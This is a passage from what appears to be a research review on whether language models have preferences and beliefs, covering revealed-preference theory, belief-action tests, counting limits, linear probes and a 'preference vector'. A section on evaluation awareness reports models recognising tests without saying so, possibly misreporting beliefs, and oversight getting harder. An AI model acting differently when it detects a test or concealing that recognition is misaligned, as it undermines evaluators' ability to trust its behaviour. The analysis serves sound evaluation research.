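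A researcher who says a model has preferences only in the sense that its choices form a stable pattern can't infer from this that the model compares values internally. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2006), Gul and Pesendorfer imagine finding that drug addicts' purchases satisfy the strong axiom of revealed preference, a stricter relative of GARP. They ask rhetorically whether economists could then conclude that the brain has no separate functions, since addicts maximize a utility function. If consistent purchases can't refute a theory about how the brain works, the same reasoning suggests that a model's consistent answers can't establish a theory about its neural network.

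### Attributing beliefs and wants in order to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett connected preferences to prediction through what he called the intentional stance. An observer who takes this stance works out what a system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purposes, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If this works reliably, Dennett held, the system really has those beliefs and wants. One of his examples is a programmer's remark that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". An opponent could use the remark to predict the program's moves, although no line of its code stated this tendency, which came from the combined effect of many other rules.

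In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it lets someone compress the data, describing them more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description gets some items wrong. The choices that Mazeika and colleagues collected fit this standard well, because a fitted mean and variance for each outcome predict most of the pairwise choices.

But a compact pattern isn't necessarily a pattern of preference. In a blog post applying Dennett's view to language models, Wilder, Smolin's co-author, argues that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. For a system to have beliefs, the predictions must come from treating it as at least roughly rational. Wilder adds that any behaviour looks rational if an observer is free to attribute strange enough beliefs and wants, so the observer needs a standard for what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances.

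The program that adds up scores for pleasant words makes perfectly transitive choices, but a Dennettian can still deny that it values good outcomes. If we assume it wants good outcomes, we can predict many of its choices, but not that it will rank a spoiled picnic above the cure for a deadly disease. If we assume it adds up word scores, we can predict all its choices.

Wilder also raises the difficulty of saying what has the beliefs or preferences. The candidates include the network, the network with a particular system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the network with a whole conversation. Llama's simulated politicians, for example, could each count as an agent with preferences even if the network has none of its own.

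### Preferences as causes

Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that the preferences in economic theories are real mental states. They compare them to electrons, which physicists accept as real although nobody observes them directly. They also object to limiting a theory's content to its evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise accept only choices as evidence and still have a theory about what causes them. (The author of *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because some of its content can't be revealed by any choice procedure.)

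Dietrich and List argue that preferences are real because scientists provisionally accept the things their best theories require, as physicists accepted the Higgs boson before anyone detected it. The best theories of economic decisions require relations that play the role of preferences. That role includes motivating actions, and playing it is a sign of a mental state. They conclude that economists should treat preferences as real unless there is some independent reason to doubt the theories. This doesn't commit economists to finding a utility function in particular neurons, since Dietrich and List also reject replacing explanations in terms of mental states with explanations in terms of brain processes.

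The argument is weaker for language models, because there is no equally well-established theory of their choices. Researchers are still trying to determine whether those choices come from a stored value for each outcome, imitation or simpler shortcuts. Dietrich and List also concede that if choices are perfectly consistent and fit exactly one ranking, the ranking contains no information that the choices don't. We might then regard the question of whether the ranking is real as mainly metaphysical. The difference between the two views matters in practice when several explanations fit the same choices.

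In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of apples produces both choices, but the guest isn't irrational. The guest may be polite, or may want to be admired for good manners. The host could find out which by leaving the room. A polite guest would still leave the largest apple for someone else, while a guest who only wanted admiration might take it.

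Someone who identifies preferences with patterns of choice can argue that the host has simply observed another choice. Politeness and the desire for admiration are different patterns, and the difference appears once the data include choices the guest makes alone. The argument is correct about this example, but the host needed a hypothesis about the guest's reasons to know that leaving the room would be informative. The argument also doesn't cover Ned Block's machine, whose stored replies could match a person's in every conversation up to a given length. To say how the machine differs from a person, we have to describe how it produces its replies.

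### Describing and explaining

The philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes models that explain a phenomenon from those that only describe it, which he calls phenomenal models. Snell's law, for example, predicts how much a ray of light bends when it enters glass, but it doesn't explain why light bends. A model that offers a mechanism may provide what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, which shows how the phenomenon could come about, or a how-actually explanation, which identifies the mechanism that produces it.

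*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) illustrates a how-possibly explanation with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of counters on a grid and moved any counter if fewer than perhaps a third of its neighbours were of its own type. The grid became segregated, even though this rule represents only a mild preference for similar neighbours. The result undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, but it doesn't establish how any real city became segregated.

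A fitted utility function is a phenomenal model of a language model's choices. The hypothesis that the network computes those utilities and compares them turns this model into a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation would require evidence that the network carries out those steps.

Konigsberg's *Beyond Behavior* makes a related distinction in AI evaluation between performance claims, such as "GPT-4 scores 86% on this test", and construct claims, such as "GPT-4 understands language", which are about a property that the score is supposed to indicate. Konigsberg cites a 2023 experiment by Shi and colleagues, who added an irrelevant sentence to school math problems. In some conditions, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and other models fell by more than 20 percentage points, although the arithmetic hadn't changed.

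Konigsberg concludes that better benchmarks can't establish construct claims, because any test that records only inputs and outputs leaves several mechanisms possible. That is true, but the experiment also recorded only inputs and outputs, and its results were still evidence against the hypothesis that the models worked from the logical structure of each problem. New prompts can narrow down the possible mechanisms considerably, but never to one. The argument is therefore strongest against conclusions drawn from one fixed set of answers, which is what most consistency tests provide.

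Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices, predicts them well but may not use the process that people use to make them. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reports that its developers trained it on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. On tasks left out of its training, it predicted choices better than models designed for those tasks. But its predictions often still fit people's choices after researchers removed the task instructions or made them misleading, which suggests that it wasn't using what the instructions meant. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that without tests of the process, researchers may reward "behavioural ventriloquism" and mistake it for progress in modelling cognition.

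### Why researchers need behaviour to interpret internal states

Outputs alone may not show what process produced them, but Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that looking inside the network while ignoring behaviour wouldn't show this either. Suppose researchers find an internal state that tracks whether a model treats a statement as true. The state could be a belief, or it could be what philosophers call acceptance, relying on a statement for some purpose without necessarily believing it. An electrician may believe that a wire is dead but treat it as live because a mistake would be fatal. Acceptance changes with the stakes, while belief should change only with the evidence, so researchers have to vary the two separately and observe what the model does.

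Friedman and Duede give another example, from research on weakly electric fish, which locate objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. When they observed fish catching prey, they realized that whole-body signals mostly come from other fish, whereas prey produces signals in a small area. They then applied small-area signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had not revealed.

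This is a strong argument about evidence, but it doesn't show that an internal state consists only of behaviour, since the filter existed before anyone knew which signals to apply. The two views still overlap. Dietrich and List also hold that a state counts as a preference partly because of its role in motivating action. On either view, a number inside a network that never affected any choice would not be a preference.

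Herrmann and Levinstein proposed standards in 2024 that combine internal and behavioural evidence. As Friedman and Duede summarize them, an internal representation has to meet four conditions to count as a belief:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should be correct where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It should fit logically with the model's other representations, so that the model doesn't represent both a statement and its negation as true.
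- **Uniformity.** The model should represent truth in the same way across subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- **Use.** The representation should help to produce the model's output.

Some candidates have already failed the accuracy condition. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested a probe, a simple model that reads a quantity from a network's activations. Other researchers had trained it on affirmative statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". It failed on negated statements, so it had not been detecting truth in general.

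The four conditions were proposed for beliefs. Accuracy has no direct counterpart for preferences, which aren't true or false in the same way, but the other three conditions carry over. If a model represents care as more important than loyalty, that representation should fit with its other priorities, be present in different kinds of task and affect the answers. A structural consistency test provides evidence only about coherence, and only for the answers, not the representation. Even meeting all four conditions may not be enough for belief, since Friedman and Duede point out that many representations would meet the criteria for both belief and acceptance.

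### What "the model ranks care above loyalty" could mean

A claim about a decision process can be more or less detailed. David Marr's three levels help to distinguish the versions: the problem being solved (computational), the procedure used to solve it (algorithmic) and the machinery that carries out the procedure (implementational).

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two kinds of equivalence between systems. As Richardson and colleagues explain, two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also follow the same algorithm and have the same functional architecture, meaning the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues consider strong equivalence too strict for comparing brains with computers, so they rename it "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a looser match on seven features of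 a process, such as trial and revision. This section uses "strong" in Pylyshyn's sense.

In the averaged results from Wasson and colleagues, four of five models ranked violations of physical care as worse than violations of loyalty. Comparing a language model with an imaginary judge helps show what "the model ranks care above loyalty" might mean. The judge sorts each situation under a moral principle, consults a list that puts care above loyalty, and picks the violation of the higher principle as worse.

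| Version of the claim | What would make it true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak equivalence | Over a stated range of situations, the model gives the same answers as the judge | The model picks the loyalty violation as worse in pairs within that range |
| Some causal role | A state inside the model registers which principle is at stake and affects the answer | Changing that state leaves the answers the same |
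| Same algorithm | The model sorts both situations under principles and compares the principles' ranks | The model compares severities, or handles each pair separately |
| Strong equivalence | The model also builds these steps from the same basic operations as the judge | The model has no single operation that corresponds to consulting the list |
| Implementation | Particular attention heads and neurons carry out the steps | Disabling those components leaves the answers the same |

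Weak equivalence is a claim about the model's outputs, and the other rows are claims about the process that produces them. The last row adds where in the network the ranking takes place. That isn't a stricter sense of "ranks", since a retrained copy of the model might do the ranking with different components.

Even the claim about outputs needs qualification. The care violations in that study were also the more severe ones, so a model that only compared severity would agree with the judge on every pair. The two would disagree if a tester paired pinching a friend with selling military secrets to an enemy, because the judge would have to call the pinch worse. Any sensible model would probably pick the treason, so the claim is almost certainly false unless its range is restricted. A more plausible claim is that the model picks the care violation when the two violations are equally severe, but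 the sets in that study can't test this.

People in this debate disagree about which row of the table is enough for a preference. Milton Friedman would accept weak equivalence over the relevant range, and Gul and Pesendorfer would deny that the other rows belong to economics. A Dennettian would also require that, across a wide range of situations, treating the model as a rational agent predicts its answers better than simpler descriptions do. Mentalists require at least a state with a causal role. Hardly anyone requires strong equivalence to say that a model has a preference, so showing that a transformer works differently from a brain doesn't refute the claim that it has one.

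### Which part of the dispute is about a word

Suzuki and Sugawara observe that the debate over whether language models explain human language is partly verbal, because the participants don't say what they mean by "explanation". The debate over whether models have preferences is partly verbal for the same reason. We can find out how much of a disagreement is verbal by restating it without the disputed word. Suppose two researchers agree about which situations a model's ranking covers, which internal states affect its answers, and how those answers would change if developers retrained it on one pair of options. Only one of them calls this a preference. Their remaining disagreement is about the word, so no experiment on the model could settle it.

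Even if a preference is only a stable pattern of choice, experiments can help determine whether a model has one, because calling a pattern stable implies a prediction about new contexts. Friedman and Duede describe a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, who asked language models for their views on topics such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between actions such as using disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated the topic or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. If a long conversation can also change how a model ranks care and loyalty, then "the model ranks care above loyalty" is true only in certain conversations.

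People who identify preferences with patterns also have a reason to ask what in the network sustains those patterns. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, hold that the structures linguists describe are real patterns in Dennett's sense, but they give particular weight to probes and causal interventions because these methods begin to show why a model produces its outputs. In the moral case, making the loyalty violation the more serious one will reverse a ranking that depends on severity but not one that depends on the principles alone.

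## Behavioural tests that say more about the process

A tester who sees only outputs can still rule out some processes by finding a prompt for which two candidate processes would give different answers. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a country with two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. In one condition, the researchers told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that people treat the currencies differently, and gave as evidence that people preferred 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits. But people would prefer the larger amount even if they valued the currencies equally. A model that works out people's tastes from their choices should therefore ignore this evidence, whereas a model that copies whatever people reportedly prefer should start to favour Tanas. The paper supports the copying explanation.

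### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model stores a value for each outcome and those values drive its behaviour in general, they should affect more than its answers to questions about the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in seven models. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues did, using four lists of outcomes: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals, and enacting policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and list.

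They then told each model that it was taking part in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Each model wrote two entries for the same task, one when promised an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one when promised an outcome from the bottom third. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, ranked saving 60 humans near the top of its animal list and saving one jellyfish near the bottom. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

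For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman varied other parts of the prompt. The percentages leave out ties.

| Difference between the two prompts | Entry expected to be better | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred reward | Preferred reward | 51.2% |
| With or without an instruction to make a great effort | With the instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
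| Harmful reward or no reward | No reward | 59.5% |

The models could therefore write better than they did by default, and the judges could detect the difference. Offering a preferred reward did not produce this improvement. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably help either, nor did letting the models reason before writing. The 95% confidence interval for the preferred reward runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible. More than half of the reward comparisons ended in ties, which also suggests that the essays differed little.

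These results are evidence against a process in which a model's effort increases with the value it assigns to the outcome it could bring about. They don't rule out a ranking that the model uses only when choosing. Such a model could score "60 humans" and "one jellyfish" whenever a prompt offers them as options A and B, but never use those scores when writing an essay.

They also leave open the possibility that a model cares about the outcomes but doesn't believe the story. In a forum discussion of the study, *do llms have desires*, one commenter points out that it is hard to write a realistic scenario in which human lives depend on an essay. The reply is that a more elaborate story might reveal to the models what the researchers want, and that others can try different scenarios. Harmful rewards made the writing worse, so the models weren't ignoring the sponsor altogether, which partly answers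 the objection. But a model trained to avoid harmful requests might react to such text without believing that its essay would have any consequences.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern", but this holds only for harms that would require the preferences to motivate work. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether models' preferences between entities predict what they do. In Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the preferences matched the models' donation advice and patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Many models will be used mainly to make choices, such as which charity to recommend for a donation, and preferences that affect only choices could still do damage there.

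Preferences inferred from one kind of choice don't fully predict even other kinds of choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict outcomes in games. The comparison used only the final round of each game, where a player has no later decisions to plan for, so differences in planning couldn't explain a mismatch. The predictions were still wrong, most consistently about how much money the model itself earned. For the partner's earnings and the effect on the environment, the mismatch depended on the game and the model.

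### Whether a stated probability accounts for a decision

Belief-action tests check whether a model acts on the probability it states. If it does, that probability should contain everything its decisions reveal about the facts, and its decisions should change when the probability changes. Yamin and colleagues turned these two predictions into exact conditions.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease. In separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. Later tests show that 30 of the 100 patients have it. If the 30% summed up everything the model used, the patients it diagnosed should be no more likely to be ill than the others, so about 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 should have the disease. If the true numbers are 24 of the 40 and 6 of the 60, the model's decisions drew on information that its stated probability left out. With $p$ for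 the stated probability, $a$ for the action and $\theta$ for whether the patient is ill, the condition is

$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

which means that among patients with the same $p$, the action carries no further information about $\theta$.

A model that reported random numbers and diagnosed patients by coin flip would meet this condition, because its actions would contain no information about the patients. The second condition therefore requires the actions to change with the stated probability. With three possible actions, this could look as follows.

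| Stated probability | Rules out disease | Defers | Diagnoses disease | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.9 |

The last column scores ruling out as 0, deferring as 0.5 and diagnosing as 1. An action's score represents how much better that action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The tester may choose any scores that aren't all equal, and the model passes if some choice makes the average score rise whenever the mix of actions changes. The model passes here even though deferral becomes more common and then less common. If it returned at 90% to the mix it had at 10%, no choice of scores would let it pass.

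The scores can take any values, so the test makes no assumption about which outcomes should score higher. A model that diagnosed the disease less often as its stated probability of the disease rose could also pass, with scores that rank wrong diagnoses above correct ones.

Both conditions follow from a broad definition of a near-rational agent. Such an agent picks the probabilities of its actions, $q_a$, to maximize

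$$\sum_a q_a\,\mathrm{EU}_a(p) - C(q)$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_a(p)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ given the belief $p$, and $C$ is a penalty that depends on the mix of actions. Different penalties produce different kinds of imperfect choice, including the softmax and every random utility model. The patient's details enter the formula only through $p$, so two patients with the same $p$ get the same mix of actions, whether or not they are ill. That gives the first condition.

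Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers trained a separate program to predict who was ill from the model's stated probability, then added the model's action as an input. Adding the action reduced the prediction error by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama. On the second condition, nine combinations clearly passed and one, Llama on children with fever, clearly failed. In the other six, the actions may not have moved reliably with the stated probability.

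A model can fail the first condition even if its statements and decisions come from the same mechanism. For example, a model might use one internal estimate for both but round it to the nearest 10% when reporting it. It would then report 30% for a patient at 26% and for another at 34%, while its decisions would depend on the unrounded estimates and so reveal more about who is ill. Something as harmless as this could explain the stronger models' small failures. But the failures do show that the reported number isn't the whole of the belief behind the decisions.

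### The limit of black-box testing

The paper's most important result is Yamin and colleagues' proof that the two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, apart from a technical relaxation of the penalty $C$. If a model meets both, there is a utility function and a penalty for which a near-rational agent that truly held the stated probabilities would produce exactly the same joint pattern of statements, actions and illnesses. No statistical analysis of those three quantities could then show that the model isn't such an agent.

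Like Afriat's theorem, this one establishes only that a suitable agent exists. A model could pass because a single estimate drives both its statement and its decision, or because two separate mechanisms agree closely enough. A tester can conclude at most that, on the cases tested, the model is indistinguishable from an agent that believes what it reports (observational equivalence). Yamin and colleagues describe this as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving it, and add that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting.

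The limit applies when the data come from one decision task and researchers assume nothing about the model's utilities. Adding tasks gives more predictions to test. A belief about a patient shouldn't depend on how the answer will be used, so the researchers also asked for the probability while telling the model how they would score the answer's accuracy. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original prompt, while Llama's changed substantially more.

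The probabilities should also be consistent with each other. Suppose a model's output puts the probability of high blood pressure at 40% for patients like this one, and the probability of heart disease at 50% for those who have it and 10% for those who don't. The overall probability it gives for heart disease should be 26%. The models typically missed the correct total by more than a simple statistical program did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here. A model's stated probabilities can therefore guide its decisions fairly well even when they are inconsistent with each other.

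### Pushing a procedure until it fails

Some processes give the same answers in ordinary cases and different answers only in harder ones. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan gave 126 versions of language models a list such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items it contained. They made the lists longer until a model could no longer count them reliably.

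A model that counts by adding one for each item should be right at any length that fits in the prompt. A model that only estimates the count should make errors that grow gradually as the number of items increases. A model with a limited number of internal states, one for each successive item, should count exactly until it runs out of states and then lose track completely.

Dai and Fan found the third pattern. The models were accurate up to some length, always far below their advertised maximum input length, and then suddenly gave answers such as 500 or 1,000 that could be far from the true count. Changing the repeated letter or the separator moved the limit in several models, sometimes even when the number of tokens barely changed. This is evidence against a single abstract counter that works the same way for any symbol. Versions that reason before answering often used several times as many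 tokens for little gain, and some did worse. Dai and Fan compare the process to counting on fingers.

The comparison raises a problem for their wider conclusion that the models only appear to follow a rule, because a person who counts on fingers does follow a rule until the fingers run out. The collapse rules out a procedure that works at every length, but it could come from either a real procedure with limited storage or a learned imitation of one. The sudden jump to round numbers would also fit a model that stops counting and guesses once a list looks too long.

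To learn more, Dai and Fan had to look inside a model, Gemma 3 27B. It made its first error at 27 items and soon gave the answer 60 for lists of different lengths. A direction in its hidden states tracked the count precisely while its answers were right, but stopped tracking it precisely when they went wrong. When Dai and Fan copied in hidden states from a prompt with a different number of items, the model's answer changed. However, setting the count along that direction to the correct value in failed runs did not reliably correct the answer, so the count involves more than that one direction. They found similar directions in a second open model but could not examine the proprietary models, whose limits might have other causes.

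Researchers could test preferences in the same way, for instance by adding features to each option until the choices no longer fit a utility function. An abrupt failure would suggest a limit on how many features the model can track, while a gradual one would be more consistent with noisy weighing.

### Testing a theory of how people choose

A theory of human decision-making can also supply predictions. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) used one in which people first decide what kind of choice they face. Someone who buys jam in an organic farm shop may see it as a treat and focus more on quality. In a convenience store, the same person may see it as a staple and focus more on price.

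The theory predicts more than a shift towards the expensive jam. Suppose the expensive jar costs $4 more and scores 30 points higher on quality, and that the logit gap in its favour is

$$\alpha_Q \times 30 - \alpha_P \times 4$$

where $\alpha_Q$ and $\alpha_P$ are the weights on quality and price. In the convenience store the weights are 0.05 and 0.5, so the gap is −0.5 and a model chooses the expensive jar 38% of the time. The farm shop could change the weights to 0.08 and 0.3, which makes the gap 1.2 and the probability 77%. But a process that leaves the weights alone and simply adds 1.7 to the expensive jar's score would have exactly the same effect.

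Now the tester raises the price difference to $8. With the new weights, the gap falls to 0, so the model chooses the expensive jar 50% of the time. It chooses that jar 31% of the time with the fixed bonus, because the gap falls to −0.8. Varying prices and qualities in this way lets a researcher distinguish the two processes using only the model's choices.

Sun and colleagues ran 140,000 such trials, with five pairs of cues that presented a purchase as either a pleasure or a practical task. All 12 models chose the expensive option more often after the pleasure cues, on average more than twice as often. But in the ten models whose logits they could analyse, both weights shifted in the predicted directions in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. Both shifted in the opposite directions in another 12%, and in the rest only one shifted as predicted.

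The fixed bonus doesn't fit well either. It would have changed every logit gap equally, but across the Gemma and Qwen models, a cue changed the gap most when the model was undecided without it. This pattern fits the first stage of the theory, where context affects how the chooser classifies the problem. The effect of showing the models example purchases before an ordinary question fits that stage too. The models chose the expensive option 74% of the time after eight pleasurable examples, compared with 49% after eight practical ones.

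The models' choices had a sensible structure with either kind of cue. They chose the expensive product less often when its price went up and more often when its quality went up. All the models would have passed a test that checked only for this pattern, and the test would have missed the failure to reweight.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models decide by different mechanisms from people. They also state that similar behaviour "does not imply mechanistic correspondence", since other theories may predict the same choices. Because no people answered the same questions, their conclusion that the mechanisms differ assumes that the theory is right about people and that the cues, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from templates, would affect people as intended. It is safer to conclude that most of these models' responses to the cues don't follow this theory's account of attention.

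### When a model recognizes a test

All of these tests rely on the model treating the prompt as it would treat a similar request from an ordinary user. If it recognizes a test, it might give consistent answers because it expects the tester to check for consistency. Its consistency would then be evidence only of how it behaves when tested.

Some recent models can often recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time. We can't infer from this how often the model would recognize a preference survey, and a model that recognizes a test may not change its answers because of it.

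A tester can't rule out that a model recognised a test just because the model never mentioned it. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. In most preference tests the model outputs a single token, so it has no room to voice a suspicion. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from tests before release, that several of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, so oversight in general may also be getting harder.

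However, recognising a test might explain why a model would aim to look consistent, but not how it produces answers that agree across thousands of separate conversations. Recognition could more easily explain a lack of transfer, because a model that treats the writing competition as an experiment has no reason to think that a better essay will save anyone.

If recognition produces the order, a model should choose less consistently among the same options when they come up during realistic work. Mazeika and colleagues found similar utilities when they placed their questions inside programming logs, which is some evidence against this hypothesis, but only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Those models are much older than Claude Opus 4.6, and a formal choice between two labelled outcomes may look like a test wherever it appears. A better comparison would hide the choice inside a task, such as drafting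 a budget in which the model has to fund one of two projects, and check whether the ranking from the survey predicts which one it funds.

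## Finding a preference inside the model: probes and steering

With an open-weight model, researchers can record the activations and train a probe to predict the fitted utilities from them. They can also steer the model by changing the activations, then observe whether its choices change.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher has already fitted a utility to each of several thousand outcomes. The researcher shows the language model one outcome at a time and records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, usually near the end of the prompt. Each outcome now has a long list of numbers $x$ and a utility $u$. The researcher then looks for a single list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring

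$$\hat{u} = w \cdot x + b$$

as close as possible to $u$ across all the outcomes. If hidden states had only two numbers, the weights were 0.5 and −1, and $b$ was 0.2, then an outcome with the hidden state (3, 1) would get a predicted utility of 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7.

A hidden state has thousands of numbers (5,376 in Gemma-3-27B), and the researcher may have fewer outcomes than that. In that case, a probe has enough weights to match almost any list of utilities exactly, even a random one. Researchers therefore penalize large weights and test the probe on outcomes they left out of the fit.

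A probe that predicts new utilities well shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, hidden states may reveal a prompt's length even when the length doesn't affect the choice. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, places such claims on a scale. At the weak end, a probe can extract a signal that correlates with some feature, such as the height of a red mug. At the strong end, changing the signal makes the model respond as it would if the mug were higher.

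A linear probe also can't settle whether a model values each option separately or only compares them. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, explains why. For two options A and B,

$$w \cdot (x_A - x_B) = w \cdot x_A - w \cdot x_B$$

so reading a comparison from the difference between two hidden states is the same as reading a value from each and subtracting. The form of the probe puts a value on every option, whether or not the network does.

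### Three ways a probe can mislead

A flexible probe may succeed by memorizing. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A researcher gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then trains a second probe to predict the labels. The network can't have learned these labels, so the second probe can only succeed by memorizing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on arbitrary ones has a selectivity of only 5 points.

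Memorizing helps in that test because the same words come up again, but it helps much less when every test item is new. In a control from *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels for a parity task (whether a count is odd or even) scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels scored above 99.9%.

A probe may also learn shortcuts that work only within familiar topics. If a model dislikes harmful requests and likes writing fiction, a probe could predict many of its utilities just by detecting those two topics. Researchers can check for this by leaving a whole topic out of the training data and testing the probe on it. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) ran a similar test in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, using judgments based on five ethical theories. Probes trained on questions about duties worked to some extent on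 questions about virtues, but probes trained on common-sense morality performed close to chance on questions about justice. They later found that their probes partly depended on surface features of the question templates.

Finally, the wording of an option may be enough to predict its utility. To test this, a researcher can train the same kind of probe on vectors from a text encoder, a separate network that represents a text's content but doesn't choose between options. If this probe predicts utility as well as the one trained on the language model's hidden states, the original probe's success is no evidence that the model evaluates anything. If the original probe predicts better, that is some evidence, although the hidden states may simply describe the content in more detail.

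### The first probes for utilities

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from a model's hidden states as it read that outcome alone. They then checked how well the predictions reproduced the model's pairwise choices. The probes were more accurate in larger models and in later layers. In the largest models, they did almost as well as utilities fitted to each outcome individually. Mazeika and colleagues call this "direct evidence of utility representations" and conclude that coherent values exist inside the models as well as in their outputs.

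The result adds to the behavioural evidence. One formula covers all 500 outcomes, so the utilities must vary systematically with something the model represents about each outcome. The model was also shown only one outcome at a time, so this information is available before any comparison. A model that looked up a separate answer for every pair in a table would not need this information beforehand.

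But Mazeika and colleagues reported neither a text-encoder baseline nor a steering experiment. A text encoder could probably also tell a kayak from an asteroid strike. The probes' improvement with model size is ambiguous too, because larger models represent most content better and make less noisy choices, which are easier to predict. The probes are evidence that a researcher can predict a model's preferences from its hidden states, but not that the model uses a utility when it chooses.

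### The preference vector

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, started from the same kind of fitted utility and tested it much more thoroughly. They used 6,000 tasks that a user might set, such as a competition maths problem, a piece of fiction or a harmful request. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks in random order and had the model choose which one to complete. After fitting a utility to each task, they trained a probe to predict these utilities from the hidden state at the end of a prompt containing a single task. They trained the probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to set the penalty on large weights, and tested it on the last 1,000.

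The correlation between predicted and fitted utilities on the test tasks was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen, or about 75% and 89% of the variation. When Gilg and colleagues left out each of the 14 topics in turn and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872. Probes on a text encoder did worse for both models, and by a wider margin on unfamiliar topics. The wording and topic of a task therefore don't fully explain the probes' success.

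The weights of such a probe define a direction in hidden-state space, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. They argue that it is evaluative, meaning it represents how favourable a task is to the model in its current context, not just what the task is like. If so, the probe's score should change when the model's preferences change but the task stays the same.

They tested this by instructing the model to play an "evil" persona who takes pleasure in suffering. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and inserted a reply to each that did what the user asked. They then read the probe at the end of each reply and subtracted the harmless request's score from the harmful one's. These are the average differences for Gemma, with the encoder reading the same conversations.

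| Persona | Preference probe | Text-encoder probe |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil | +1.15 | −1.01 |

The preference probe scored the harmless requests higher than the harmful ones under the default persona, but lower under the evil persona. The encoder's gap between the two shrank by about two thirds under the evil persona, but the harmless requests still scored higher. A different persona, an AI that believes it has experiences, reduced the probe's gap without reversing it, so adding a persona isn't enough to cause the reversal.

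This is good evidence that the probe tracks more than the content of the request, but the clean reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both positions, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign. The encoder is also not a purely descriptive baseline, because Gilg and colleagues trained it to predict utilities. Under an instruction to lie, its scores did reverse, from favouring true statements to favouring false ones.

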